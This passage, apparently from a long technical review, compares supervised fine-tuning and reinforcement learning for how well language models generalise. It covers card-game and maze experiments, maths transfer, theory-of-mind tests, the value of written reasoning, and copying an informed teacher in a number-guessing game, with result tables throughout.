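| Navigation with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The drop to 1.3% probably overstates the damage. A model that only misnamed its turns should still get the straight stretches right, because moving forward is legal under both rules. But it would seldom reach one, because the sample routes begin with a turn and a route ends after two failed attempts.

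The starting model had already been through SFT and still chose 80.8% of moves correctly under the new rule, so the harm came from continuing SFT on one fixed rule. Without that first round of SFT, every RL run on the card game failed, because the original model rambled instead of giving an answer that the program could score. RL also could not restore the navigation skill of a model that had been through too much SFT.

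RL's gains on the card game were small and depended on practice with retries. With one attempt per hand, RL added about 0.5 points under the new rule, and with ten attempts it added 6. The SFT examples contained only a single correct answer to each hand, so Chu and colleagues also ran SFT on examples that included errors and feedback. Accuracy under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that SFT inherently memorises. But those examples also used only one rule, so the experiment did not test whether more varied rules would help.

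The researchers also kept the rules fixed and changed what the model saw. On 18 navigation routes, most of them in other cities, the starting model completed 3, the SFT model 2 and the RL model 14. The RL model did much better than the starting model, while the SFT model completed only one route fewer.

Both tasks test whether a model can apply a rule to information it already has, so it doesn't need to ask for anything. In AR-Bench's number game, the model has to obtain its information, but the rules never change. Continuing to apply an old rule therefore can't explain why the fine-tuned models won no number games.

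### Instructions that never varied

*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys results on both sides of the dispute and warns that many are only correlational. The most direct reply it cites, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025), uses the same card game and suggests that the SFT model ignored the new rule because the rule had never varied in training. This fits how the loss works, because a sentence that is identical in every example can't help the model predict which answer comes next, so SFT does little to train the model to use it.

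They tested the idea by stating a new rule in the prompt but scoring answers by the old one. In one task, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the prompt gave the four moves new names. After SFT, two models solved none of the puzzles when scored by the new names, but 93% and 90% when scored by the old ones. The models could still plan their moves but kept using the old names.

The card game gave a less consistent result. Under the mismatched scoring, the Llama model solved 68% of hands, close to its 71% in the ordinary game. The Qwen model solved only 1%, so it was not simply applying the old values.

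Lin and colleagues then varied the rules during training. In Sokoban, they named the moves with random words in each example, and success with unseen names rose from zero to between 84% and 92%. In the card game, they varied the values of the picture cards but kept them at 10 or below. The table shows the share of hands solved, with Qwen2.5-7B first and Llama-3.1-8B second.

| Training | Picture cards worth 10 | Worth 5 | Worth 11, 12 and 13 |
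|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers, one rule | 61% / 71% | 23% / 0% | 6% / 0% |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 78% / 82% | 71% / 64% | 7% / 6% |
| SFT with written reasoning, varied rules | 96% / 97% | 93% / 93% | 89% / 89% |
| RL | 93% / 92% | 80% / 87% | 80% / 76% |

Training on varied rules taught the models to read the value of a card, but it barely helped with the rule change that Chu and colleagues tested. Their change introduced the values 11, 12 and 13, which were new to the models, whereas a value of 5 keeps the arithmetic within the range seen in training. The original test therefore changed the arithmetic as well as the rule, and SFT solved it only when the demonstrations included written reasoning.

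The researchers took that reasoning from a Qwen3-8B model they had first trained with RL on the same game, and they kept only its correct answers. The result shows that SFT can teach a method that also works on new numbers, but RL had helped to produce the examples. The researchers also picked each training method's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

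A fixed prompt is also not enough to cause the failure. In the experiments by Chu and colleagues, models trained with RL also saw only one fixed rule during training, yet their accuracy under the new rule rose. A plausible reason is that RL changes the model less once nearly every attempt succeeds, because the advantages are then close to zero, whereas SFT keeps raising the probability of the demonstrated words. Neither paper tested this explanation.

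### Whose solutions, and how many

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons used too little SFT data, and often the wrong kind. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on 12 other benchmarks, covering science, planning, common sense and several languages. Because these benchmarks introduce unfamiliar subjects rather than changed rules, the study tests the general claim about SFT but does not repeat the card experiment.

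RL training used GRPO with eight attempts per problem. The solutions for SFT came from two models, the larger Qwen3-14B and the model that RL had produced. The smaller SFT datasets had one correct solution for each problem the source model could solve. The larger ones had as many solutions as RL had made attempts, and about 71% of those solutions were wrong.

| Training | Solutions | Average on 12 benchmarks |
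|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| RL | about 138,000 attempts | 43.8 |
| SFT on the larger model's solutions | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT on a 70:30 mix, mostly from the RL-trained model | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT on the larger model's solutions | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT on a 90:10 mix, mostly from the RL-trained model | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

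The evidence supports a tie between SFT and RL, although Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise better. The difference between 44.4 and 43.8 is about one standard error, before allowing for variation between training runs, which the researchers lacked the resources to measure. With a different starting model, the best SFT mix scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

SFT matched RL only when it was trained mostly on solutions from a model that RL had already trained. Even with 138,000 solutions from the larger model, it remained seven points behind. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) also found that the source of the solutions matters. Training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 gave a lower training loss than training on solutions from gpt-oss-120b, but the resulting model generalised worse.

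The choice of problems may also matter. SFT did better on the general benchmarks when Hou and colleagues dropped the problems that the RL run had never solved, which GRPO in effect skips. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) makes a similar argument about models that read images, and proposes filtering the SFT data to close the gap with RL.

Part of the gap between SFT and RL may come from answer formatting rather than reasoning. In the comparison with one solution per problem, the model trained with RL scored nine points higher than the one fine-tuned on the larger model's solutions. About 70% of that lead came from MMLU-Pro and a variant of it. The SFT model scored about 1% on these, probably because of how it formatted its answers, as in Playpen. Some of the benefit of more or different data could also come from better formatting.

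### Rare methods and a theorem about coverage

To find out what the extra solutions added, Hou and colleagues had another model label the methods used in each one. It found 138 methods, including the pigeonhole principle and proof by induction. A few were very common but most were rare, and larger datasets contained more examples of the rare ones.

They then ran SFT on solutions that used only the common methods and compared the result with SFT on the unrestricted set. On MMLU-Pro, the restricted model used rare methods in 455 answers and got 40 right, while the unrestricted model used them in 550 and got 108 right. Practice with rare methods evidently made the model better at using them, though these counts don't show how much the overall score improved.

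The researchers explain the pattern with a simplified one-layer network. Each training question has K correct methods, and its wording contains a separate cue for each method. The network already maps each cue to its answer, so training only changes how much attention it gives each cue. In the SFT data, one method is common and the others are rare. Let pₖ be the share of demonstrations that use method k. Each test question contains only one cue, so only one method works.

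For large K, they prove three results:

- After RL, the chance of a wrong answer is at most of order 1/K³, whichever methods the test requires.
- After SFT, the same holds if every method in the test has pₖ ≥ 1/log K.
- If every method in the test has pₖ ≤ 1/K, the SFT model is right at most half the time.

The difference arises because RL raises the total probability of all correct answers, so the network learns to detect every cue equally. With SFT, the network mostly learns to detect the cue for the common method, because training raises the probability of the demonstrated answers.

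With K = 1,000, a method must appear in at least about 14% of the demonstrations to qualify for the SFT guarantee. At most six methods can do so, because the shares add up to 100%. The theorem gives no result for methods with shares between 0.1% and 14%. Collecting ten times as many demonstrations in the same proportions would leave every share pₖ unchanged, so the theorem doesn't directly explain why larger datasets helped.

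The simplified model also favors RL. It calculates the reward exactly instead of estimating it from attempts, and the network already contains every solution before training starts. A language model that almost never wins at number guessing has no such advantage.

### Training for longer

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that some studies stopped SFT too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems with long worked solutions by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at maths but worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, had risen from 64% before training to 69%, and its score on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science exam, from 44% to 63%. Across several tests, performance fell early in training and then recovered.

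Too little training can't explain the card and navigation results, because more SFT made the models worse. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy under the new instructions usually rose briefly and then collapsed. Longer training seems to help when the examples demonstrate a method that applies elsewhere, and to hurt when the model can fit the examples while ignoring the rule. The benefit also depends on the model, since one with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or nothing from the same data.

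Two studies of repeating examples got opposite results, but both results can be right because the studies reduced the data in different ways. Ren and colleagues reduced the number of problems. With the same number of training steps, eight passes over 2,500 problems gave 60% on the science exam, while one pass over 20,000 gave 47%. Hou and colleagues kept all the problems and reduced the number of solutions to each. They found that repeating the smaller set of solutions was worse than using more solutions once.

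Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same starting model, problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. However, the SFT model learned to copy solutions from a model more than twice its size, while the GRPO model had to find its own. The researchers also did not match total computation, and they don't claim a general advantage for SFT.

### From one person's beliefs to beliefs about beliefs

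Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. "Where does Anna think the onion is?" is a first-order question, and "Where does Ben think Anna thinks it is?" is a second-order one. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on first-order questions only and tested it on both kinds. The stories contain all the necessary facts, so this too tests deduction without requiring the model to ask questions.

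| Model | First-order, OpenToM | Second-order, OpenToM | First-order, ToMATO | Second-order, ToMATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.7% | 45.7% | 73.0% | 62.2% |
| SFT | 93.0% | 65.3% | 88.1% | 81.7% |
| RL | 95.0% | 74.3% | 89.3% | 84.8% |

On OpenToM, a collection of short stories, RL reached 74% on the second-order questions, nine points above SFT. The gap was largest, at 15 points, on questions about an object's exact location. On ToMATO, which uses conversations, RL led by three points. But SFT also raised scores on unseen questions by about 20 points on each dataset, so the model had learned more than the answers to its training questions.

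The comparison also changed more than the training method. The SFT model learned to answer straight away, while the RL model wrote out its reasoning first. In a separate experiment that trained on both kinds of question, RL with written reasoning scored 87.7% on second-order questions, RL without it scored 79.0%, and SFT scored 77.3%, so most of RL's lead depended on the reasoning. SFT also used a learning rate one twentieth of RL's, which may have held it back.

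Zhong and colleagues found that models trained with RL can learn shortcuts too. In ExploreToM, another collection of stories, two simple rules answer 87% of the questions without reasoning about beliefs. One of them is to name the container mentioned last. After training on those stories, SFT scored 96% and RL 94% on new questions of the same kind. On a different dataset, SFT scored 34% and RL 35%, both below the untrained model's 44%. The choice of method therefore made almost no difference when the data rewarded a shortcut.

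### What the comparisons left uncontrolled

| Comparison | Better on the changed task | Main uncontrolled differences |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues, cards and navigation | RL | RL practised with retries and feedback, and the main SFT data had neither |
| Lin and colleagues, cards | SFT with reasoning and varied rules | SFT copied an RL-trained model, and RL apparently practised with one rule |
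| Hou and colleagues, maths to other subjects | About equal | The best SFT data came mostly from an RL-trained model |
| Ren and colleagues, maths to other subjects | SFT | SFT copied a larger model, and total computation differed |
| Zhong and colleagues, first-order to second-order | RL | Only RL wrote out its reasoning, and the learning rates differed |

The replies have shown that SFT doesn't have to memorise and that whether it does can depend on the prompts and demonstrations, but they haven't shown that the method is irrelevant. Models trained with RL kept their ability to follow new instructions while training with a fixed one, and RL produced many of the demonstrations that let SFT catch up. Blaming either the method or the data is therefore somewhat misleading, because an important strength of RL is that it generates its own data.

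The card game makes it fairly easy to test whether the method or the data is at fault. A short program can find a solution to any hand under any card values and write out the steps of its search. Researchers could train one model with SFT to copy those steps and another with RL, giving both the same variety of rules and the same space for written reasoning. If the SFT model still failed with new card values, the cause could not be missing reasoning, a fixed prompt or a weak teacher.

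## Demonstrations with and without written reasoning

Written reasoning helped models trained with SFT handle new card values, and its absence may have hurt AR-Bench's student models at the number game. Writing out the reasoning could let a model do calculations that it can't do otherwise. Or SFT itself could cause the harm, if training on answers alone makes a model lose a habit of reasoning that it already had.

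### What a model can work out before it writes a digit

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32. A layer can do many things in parallel, but a calculation in which each step needs the previous result has to fit within those 32 layers unless the model writes out intermediate steps. When it does, it can read those steps while producing later tokens, and each new token gives it another pass through the layers to continue the calculation.

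In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved how much written reasoning expands the set of problems a transformer can solve. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that fixed-depth circuits of moderate size can compute. For an input of length n, writing about log n intermediate tokens first extends this only slightly. With a number of tokens proportional to n, the transformer can imitate any machine that reads the input once with a fixed amount of memory, which most theorists believe is impossible within TC⁰. With polynomially many tokens, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The last two results assume a small change to the standard architecture.

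Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a similar contrast for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. A transformer with a fixed number of layers that must answer directly has to grow in size faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. A transformer of constant size can solve both problems if it writes out the derivation. The proof of the limit on direct answers also depends on an unproved but widely believed conjecture.

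Neither paper shows that the number game is impossible without written steps, because the theorems describe what happens as problems get longer, and the four-digit game has a fixed size. Elimination also suits parallel computation unusually well. Whether 3951 fits the replies doesn't depend on whether 4831 does, so a network could in principle test all 5,040 candidates at once and pick one that fits, using only a few layers.

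Learning to do this from guesses without written reasoning is harder. The network would need something like 5,040 detectors, each comparing one number with the whole history, and the only training signal for forming them would be the digits of the teacher's next guess. Llama 3 models also pack up to three digits into one token, so they have to compute most of a guess in a single pass.

Writing out the reasoning greatly reduces the work of finding a number that fits the replies. In the sample game with the secret 3951, six candidates remain after four replies. A player who proposed numbers at random and checked each against the replies would need about 720 proposals, on average, to find one of the six. A player can find three of them with a short written argument, which starts from the fact that the guesses 2671 and 2850 both begin with 2 and both got "one in place, none misplaced".

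1. Suppose the secret contains a 2. It must come first, and it accounts for both replies.
2. The secret then can't contain 0, 1, 5, 6, 7 or 8, so its other digits are 3, 4 and 9.
3. The guess 0123 had nothing in place, so the 3 isn't last. The guess 1245 had nothing in place either, so the 4 isn't third.
4. That leaves 2394, 2439 and 2934.

If the secret has no 2, a similar argument leaves 3951, 4831 and 9351. Each line needs only a few comparisons because it can use what the earlier lines established. A model that writes only "2394" has to do the equivalent of all four lines before it writes the first digit.

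### Training that switches reasoning off

Some models already reason in writing before SFT, and training them on outputs without reasoning can stop them from doing so. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report an example from training models to play the user in a conversation. Developers can use such a simulator to train and test assistants without recruiting people. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, with its reasoning mode disabled, to predict the next message a real user would send. This stage used 21.2 million examples.

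The effect of training on reasoning was tested on MISTAKES, one of 23 datasets in SOUL, a benchmark of how well models simulate people. MISTAKES is in SOUL's role-play category, which is separate from its tests of cognition.

| Model | Accuracy on MISTAKES | Median words before answering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 60.7 | 540 |
| After SFT | 25.7 | 56 |
| After SFT, then RL | 36.0 | 1 |
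| With thought supervision before RL | 63.0 | 583 |

With the reasoning mode switched back on at test time, the model in the third row still wrote one word and scored 36.0.

For the thought supervision, Phan and colleagues used 2,155 conversations in which users had explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's replies. The model learned to write such an explanation before the user's message. This stage used only 15.8 million tokens, compared with 9.5 billion in the first stage, and its learning rate was 300 times lower. That little training could hardly have taught the model to reason from scratch, so the first stage had probably suppressed an ability the model still had.

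The recovery can't be attributed to thought supervision alone, because the model in the last row also went through RL with reasoning enabled, while the model in the third row seems to have gone through RL without it. The full recipe's score of 63.0 is also only 2.3 points above the untrained model's. MISTAKES seems to be an extreme case. Across all of SOUL, reasoning during RL added 1.5 points for the 9B model and 1.8 for a 4B version.

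The comparison is also limited because the two kinds of training have different purposes. A user simulator is supposed to sound like a person typing to a chatbot, who is often confused or wrong, while an agent that learns to question suspects or guess numbers is still trying to solve the problem. Some of the fall to 25.7 could therefore come from the change of role rather than the loss of reasoning.

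Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions, keeping them in their usual role as assistants. The example answers included an explanation but left the separate space for reasoning empty or omitted it. Qwen3-8B stopped using that space altogether on chemistry questions, yet its accuracy on them kept improving during training.

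The damage appeared on grade-school maths problems, which weren't in the training data. Qwen3-8B now produced a complete reasoning trace for only 60% of them. It got 80% right overall and 98% right when it produced a complete trace, which means it got about 53% right when it didn't. Skipping the reasoning more often on harder problems could explain part of that gap.

The cause was partly Qwen3-8B's standard template, which puts an empty reasoning block before any answer that has no reasoning trace. SFT had trained the model to reproduce that empty block. When Twist and colleagues left the block out of the loss, the model kept reasoning on nearly all the maths problems.

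This remedy didn't work for every model. After ordinary SFT with the empty block, Olmo-3-7B still produced valid traces for 80% of the maths problems. Leaving the block out of the loss reduced that to 69%. Training on traces written by GPT-5-mini, a stronger model, reduced it to 22%, mostly because Olmo's reasoning broke off partway. Adding written reasoning to the demonstrations can therefore make a model's own reasoning less reliable.

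The Llama models in AR-Bench had no separate reasoning mode. Suppressing written reasoning may still have contributed to the 70B model's fall from eight wins to none, but only if, before fine-tuning, the model sometimes worked through the replies in writing before responding.

### Scoring the steps as well as the answer

Another way to test the value of reasoning is to train models on the same problems with and without the reasoning steps. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, did this with two sets of problems. ProntoQA contains true-or-false questions that require chaining several rules, such as "every cat is a mammal" and "every mammal is an animal". GSM8K-Aug consists of arithmetic word problems.

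The researchers were mainly interested in models that reason without words. Such a model feeds a hidden vector (a list of numbers from inside the network) back into itself instead of writing out a step. This gives it extra rounds of computation, much as writing does.

| Training | ProntoQA | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 78.6% | 18.7% |
| Answers only, with hidden vectors | 78.6% | 18.3% |
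| Written steps, then the answer | 80.8% | 43.1% |
| Steps gradually moved into hidden vectors | 97.4% | 31.2% |

For the last row, training began by replacing the first written step with a hidden vector, while the model still had to predict the remaining steps in words. After every three passes through the data, training replaced another step, until only the answer remained in words. The model that scored 97.4% on ProntoQA had therefore learned from written steps but wrote none during the test.

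Hidden vectors gave the model more room to compute but brought no benefit when the loss scored only the answer. Chen and colleagues found that most of the training signal then reached the first vector and little reached the later ones, so the model had little to guide what it calculated there. A larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, showed the same pattern on arithmetic, scoring 33.0% with answers only, 33.8% with hidden vectors added and 60.2% with written steps.

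Writing out the reasoning steps barely helped on ProntoQA, but on arithmetic it beat keeping them hidden by 12 points. Text may preserve exact numbers better than a vector does. If so, the number game should resemble arithmetic more than ProntoQA, because getting one digit wrong can make the model rule out the secret.

These comparisons probably understate the value of the steps. The main arithmetic experiments used GPT-2, a very small model from 2019. Every version started from a copy that had already trained on full worked solutions for 11 passes, including the model in the first row, which then trained on answers only.

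Fine-tuning on answers without written reasoning can also teach a model some deduction. In knights-and-knaves puzzles, each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which from their statements. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) reports an experiment in which Llama3-8B was fine-tuned on answers alone, with at least one person's label changed in every answer. The model still got better at new puzzles, which memorising the answers can't explain. The researchers suggest that it learned from the labels that remained correct.

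That explanation is somewhat puzzling. The researchers randomly chose how many labels to change, from one to all of them. If every number was equally likely, a five-person puzzle had three wrong labels on average. A more capable model, GPT-4o-mini, did not improve when all the answers in its five-person training puzzles were wrong. Still, the result for Llama suggests that a model can learn something about deduction from conclusions alone.

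In a comparison from outside logic, the benefit of reasoning depended heavily on the task. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on scientific texts, with and without reasoning traces. Its accuracy at finding testable claims in grant abstracts was 93.5% with traces and 48.25% without them. The gap was only about five points when the model decided whether evidence supported a claim, and there was no gap when it judged whether an author agreed with a reviewer.

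The large gap in finding claims may come from missing or unreadable answers rather than from reasoning. The other task with a large gap was answering questions about research papers, where the researchers measured similarity to a reference answer in three ways. Without traces, the model scored almost exactly half as much on all three (43.43 against 86.85, 10.08 against 19.62, and 10.69 against 21.50). The first measure, BERTScore, is usually high for any fluent answer, so the most likely explanation is that about half of the model's answers were missing or unreadable. Its score for finding claims was also about half of its score with traces, so the same problem could have affected both tasks.

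### The same logic in sentences and in symbols

In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on 12,700 logic problems, writing out the reasoning in four styles. The first used ordinary sentences. The second defined a symbol for each fact and then reasoned in symbols. The third did the same but kept only the facts the proof needed. The fourth used symbols without defining them.

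The ProntoQA training problems needed three steps, and the ProntoQA test problems needed five. Multi-LogiEval, another collection of logic problems, was not in the training data. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B first and Qwen2.5-7B second.

| Training or prompt | ProntoQA | Multi-LogiEval |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct question | 64.6% / 90.6% | 40.5% / 37.0% |
| Untrained, examples in the prompt | 48.9% / 91.1% | 59.4% / 61.3% |
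| SFT on sentences | 99.6% / 97.4% | 71.3% / 64.3% |
| SFT on defined symbols | 99.8% / 83.8% | 59.7% / 57.7% |
| SFT on defined symbols, needed facts only | 91.0% / 96.0% | 50.8% / 61.0% |
| SFT on undefined symbols | 98.8% / 61.4% | 53.9% / 58.7% |

Ordinary sentences were the only style that beat both untrained versions of each model on both tests, though Qwen's three-point lead over prompting on Multi-LogiEval could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that sentences work better because models learn mostly from ordinary language before fine-tuning. On ProntoQA, undefined symbols raised Llama's score to 98.8% but lowered Qwen's to 61.4%. A correct proof can therefore be a poor demonstration, and the best style for one model can be a bad one for another.

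The study didn't train a model on answers alone, so it can't show how much the written reasoning added. After SFT on sentences, the models were better at making valid deductions but no better at choosing the ones they needed. Every step was logically valid in 40.9% of Llama's solutions, up from 4.5% with examples in the prompt. But the share of solutions in which the model later used the result of every step fell from 17.4% to 8.5% for Llama and from 35.1% to 5.4% for Qwen.

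The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict the final answer from a model's internal activity after each step of a long proof. If SFT had taught the models to work out the conclusion in advance, the classifier should have found the right answer earlier. For Llama, its prediction became reliably correct only slightly earlier, an average of 8.5 steps before the end after SFT on sentences, compared with 8.0 without SFT. For Qwen, it became reliably correct slightly later. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore seems to depend on working through the proof step by step, as the theory of written steps would suggest.

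### Copying the look of reasoning

Reasoning traces are also text, so a model can learn their style without learning to reason. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona warn that SFT tends to produce "reasoning mimicry", in which the steps look right but have little substance. One way to test this is to corrupt the content of the traces but keep their structure, then see whether a student model trained on them still improves.

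In maths, demonstrations with written reasoning keep much of their benefit even when the reasoning contains errors. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that a model trained only on reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer averaged 63.1%, just 3.2 points lower than with correct traces. With 70% of the digits in the traces corrupted, the average was still 62%. Deleting, inserting or shuffling steps did far more harm. This suggests that the model already knew how to do the calculations and mainly learned how to organise a long solution.

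*Shape of Thought* (2025) adds that reasoning traces written by a language model can be better training material than correct solutions written by people, even when the traces end in wrong answers. This may be because the traces are closer to what the model being trained would write itself. A trace with a wrong final answer may also contain many sound steps that are still useful for training.

Pretraining gives a model too much knowledge for such a test to show what the traces themselves teach. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm, and listed each cell it considered with that cell's estimated distance from the goal. In a second dataset, the researchers swapped the traces between mazes, so each example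 contained a maze, a well-formed trace from a different maze, and the correct path through the original maze.

With 500,000 examples of one type of maze, the model trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes of that type. Adding correct traces raised this to 79.9%, and adding swapped traces raised it to 83.3%. On a second type of maze, the model trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct traces. A program that checked the traces found that none of the swapped-trace model's correct paths came with a valid search. As the researchers increased the share of swapped traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share approached 100%, so a consistent style seems to have mattered more than a correct search.

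A search of a different maze can't store useful results about the maze the model has to solve. The long trace may still help by giving the network more positions at which to compute in parallel before it begins the path. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that extra hidden vectors were useless without training on the steps, but their models had six such vectors, while a maze trace can run to thousands of tokens. The model can also keep working out the route as it writes the path, which is long, whereas a four-digit guess leaves almost no room for this.

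Training on correct traces didn't guarantee that a model learned the search algorithm either. In a smaller experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on mazes whose traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, the model solved 67.8%, and 87.9% of its correct paths came with a valid trace. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved only 16.2%, and 51.8% of its correct paths came with a valid trace. The model had learned to write convincing search records, but it followed the algorithm less reliably on longer searches.

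RL didn't correct this. On the second type of maze, further training with GRPO raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

The same swap would be easy to make in the number game. One student could learn from guesses with the correct elimination before each one, and another from the same guesses with eliminations taken from other games. If both played equally well, the benefit would come from the extra text rather than the deductions in it. If the first student uses the written eliminations, it should have a clear advantage, because an elimination from another game doesn't show which numbers are still possible in the current one.

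## Copying a teacher that already knows the answer

A reasoning trace helps a student only if the student could have worked out each step from what it has seen. If the teacher in the number game has seen the secret number, it can guess it on the first turn and win every game. A student that copies this behaviour also guesses on the first turn, but it hasn't seen the secret, so it has one chance in 5,040 of being right.

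More games or better prose would not fix this. The lowest average loss the student can reach on new games is the natural log of 5,040, or about 8.5, which it gets by giving every number the same probability. If the teacher writes "The secret is 3951, so I will guess 3951", the student still has to invent the number, but one sentence earlier. The guarantee that Foster and colleagues proved for cloning doesn't help either, because it assumes that the student could play as the teacher does, which nobody can do without knowing the secret.

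Milder versions of the problem are easy to create by accident. AR-Bench's selection rule picked a guess by comparing the candidates with the secret. Someone who writes a detective dialogue knowing who the murderer is may go straight to the decisive question without the transcript showing why.

### When a model takes its own moves as evidence

Copying an informed teacher can also cause the student to make mistakes after its first move. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize. A model that learns from records of the expert's choices, without the expert's knowledge, sees each box opened half the time and the prize always in the opened box.

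Both patterns are correct predictions about the expert. But when the model has to choose, it picks a box at random. It then treats its own choice as if an expert had made it, so it predicts a prize with certainty when the true chance is one half.

Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. After watching an expert, the right update is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor is what the expert's choice reveals about θ. If the model chose the action itself, without knowing θ, the choice reveals nothing and the factor has to go:

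P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks an action that the model chose itself. Ortega and colleagues tested the difference on five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. Its belief that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If it keeps the middle factor, that belief rises to 33% even though it won nothing. In three runs of 20 plays each with this mistake, the model settled on the wrong machine twice. In three runs without the mistake, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end. These runs used exact probabilities instead of a trained network, so they show what a perfect predictor would do, and more data would not correct the mistake.

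Ortega and colleagues argue that language models face the same problem, because people write with knowledge and intentions that don't appear in the text, but they expect the effect to be small when the observations are informative enough. This limits the problem in the number game, where each reply rules out many secret numbers for certain. A perfect predictor would never guess a number already ruled out, though it could still favour some of the remaining candidates without evidence.

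In their remedy, which resembles DAgger, the informed expert shows its own move in each situation the student reaches. In the number game, the expert would name the secret every time. The student can now learn from this because, across many games with the same guesses and replies, the secret is equally likely to be any member of the candidate set. The student with the lowest loss would therefore pick a consistent guess at random.

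Recorded games can't provide this training by themselves. If the student guesses 4567 where the teacher guessed 3951, the recording has no continuation for the student's guess. Another recording that starts with 4567 may come from a game with a different secret. Ortega and colleagues described learning from such recordings alone as an open problem.

### A teacher that knows but still asks

An informed teacher can produce good demonstrations if it acts only on what the student can see. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) built such a teacher for a shopping assistant. A customer might ask about "that jacket" in a shop with several. The assistant gets a list of the items the customer could mean, with details such as brand, price and position. On each turn it asks about one detail or ends the episode by naming an item. It can ask at most three questions, and a scripted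 customer always answers truthfully.

The oracle that wrote the demonstrations has access to the item the customer means. It still asks about whichever detail best splits the remaining items, rules out items that don't fit the reply, and names the item only when it is the only one left. Each question follows a fixed template, such as "What brand is it?", so the student learns when to ask and what to ask about, but not how to phrase the question.

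The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the oracle's moves and then applied three RL methods to copies of that model. GRPO gave every move in an attempt the same credit. ArCHer trained a critic to value each move separately. BACE, the researchers' own method, left the fine-tuned model unchanged and trained a small component to choose between a question and an answer that the model had written. The component could use a running list of the items still possible.

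The table shows results on 2,483 new requests. A correct answer added 1 point, a wrong one subtracted 1 point, and each question subtracted 0.1. The last two columns show the share of requests on which the model asked exactly as many questions as the oracle before answering, first for requests that needed two questions and then for those that needed three or more. The last group also includes a few requests that no series of questions could settle.

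| Model | Correct | Questions per request | Reward | On time, two needed | On time, three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78.2% | 0.79 | 0.486 | 5% | 6% |
| Untrained, told to answer at once | 79.2% | 0 | 0.584 | 0% | 0% |
| SFT | 99.0% | 0.43 | 0.938 | 89% | 67% |
| SFT then GRPO | 98.3% | 0.39 | 0.926 | 70% | 35% |
| SFT then ArCHer | 97.9% | 0.40 | 0.918 | 65% | 34% |
| SFT then BACE | 99.2% | 0.43 | 0.940 | 85% | 83% |

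The untrained model asked many questions, but most were offers to add something to the basket or help with something else. After SFT, the model asked about every ambiguous request and no others. Two of the three RL methods then made it slightly worse, mainly because it began answering one question too early.

Imitation succeeded here, though the test made part of the job easy. About two thirds of the requests were unambiguous, and for those the list contained only one item, so the length of the list showed whether a question was needed. Choosing when to stop asking was harder, and only 232 requests needed more than one question.

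The RL methods also had less to learn from. SFT trained on 18,600 additional synthetic episodes that all needed questions, while the RL stages used only real episodes, which rarely needed more than one question. The fine-tuned model already got nearly everything right, so in most GRPO groups, all the attempts probably earned the same reward and provided no training signal. GRPO made only 38 to 66 updates in a full pass through the data. After one of the five GRPO runs, the model answered after a single question on 84% of the requests that needed two or more.

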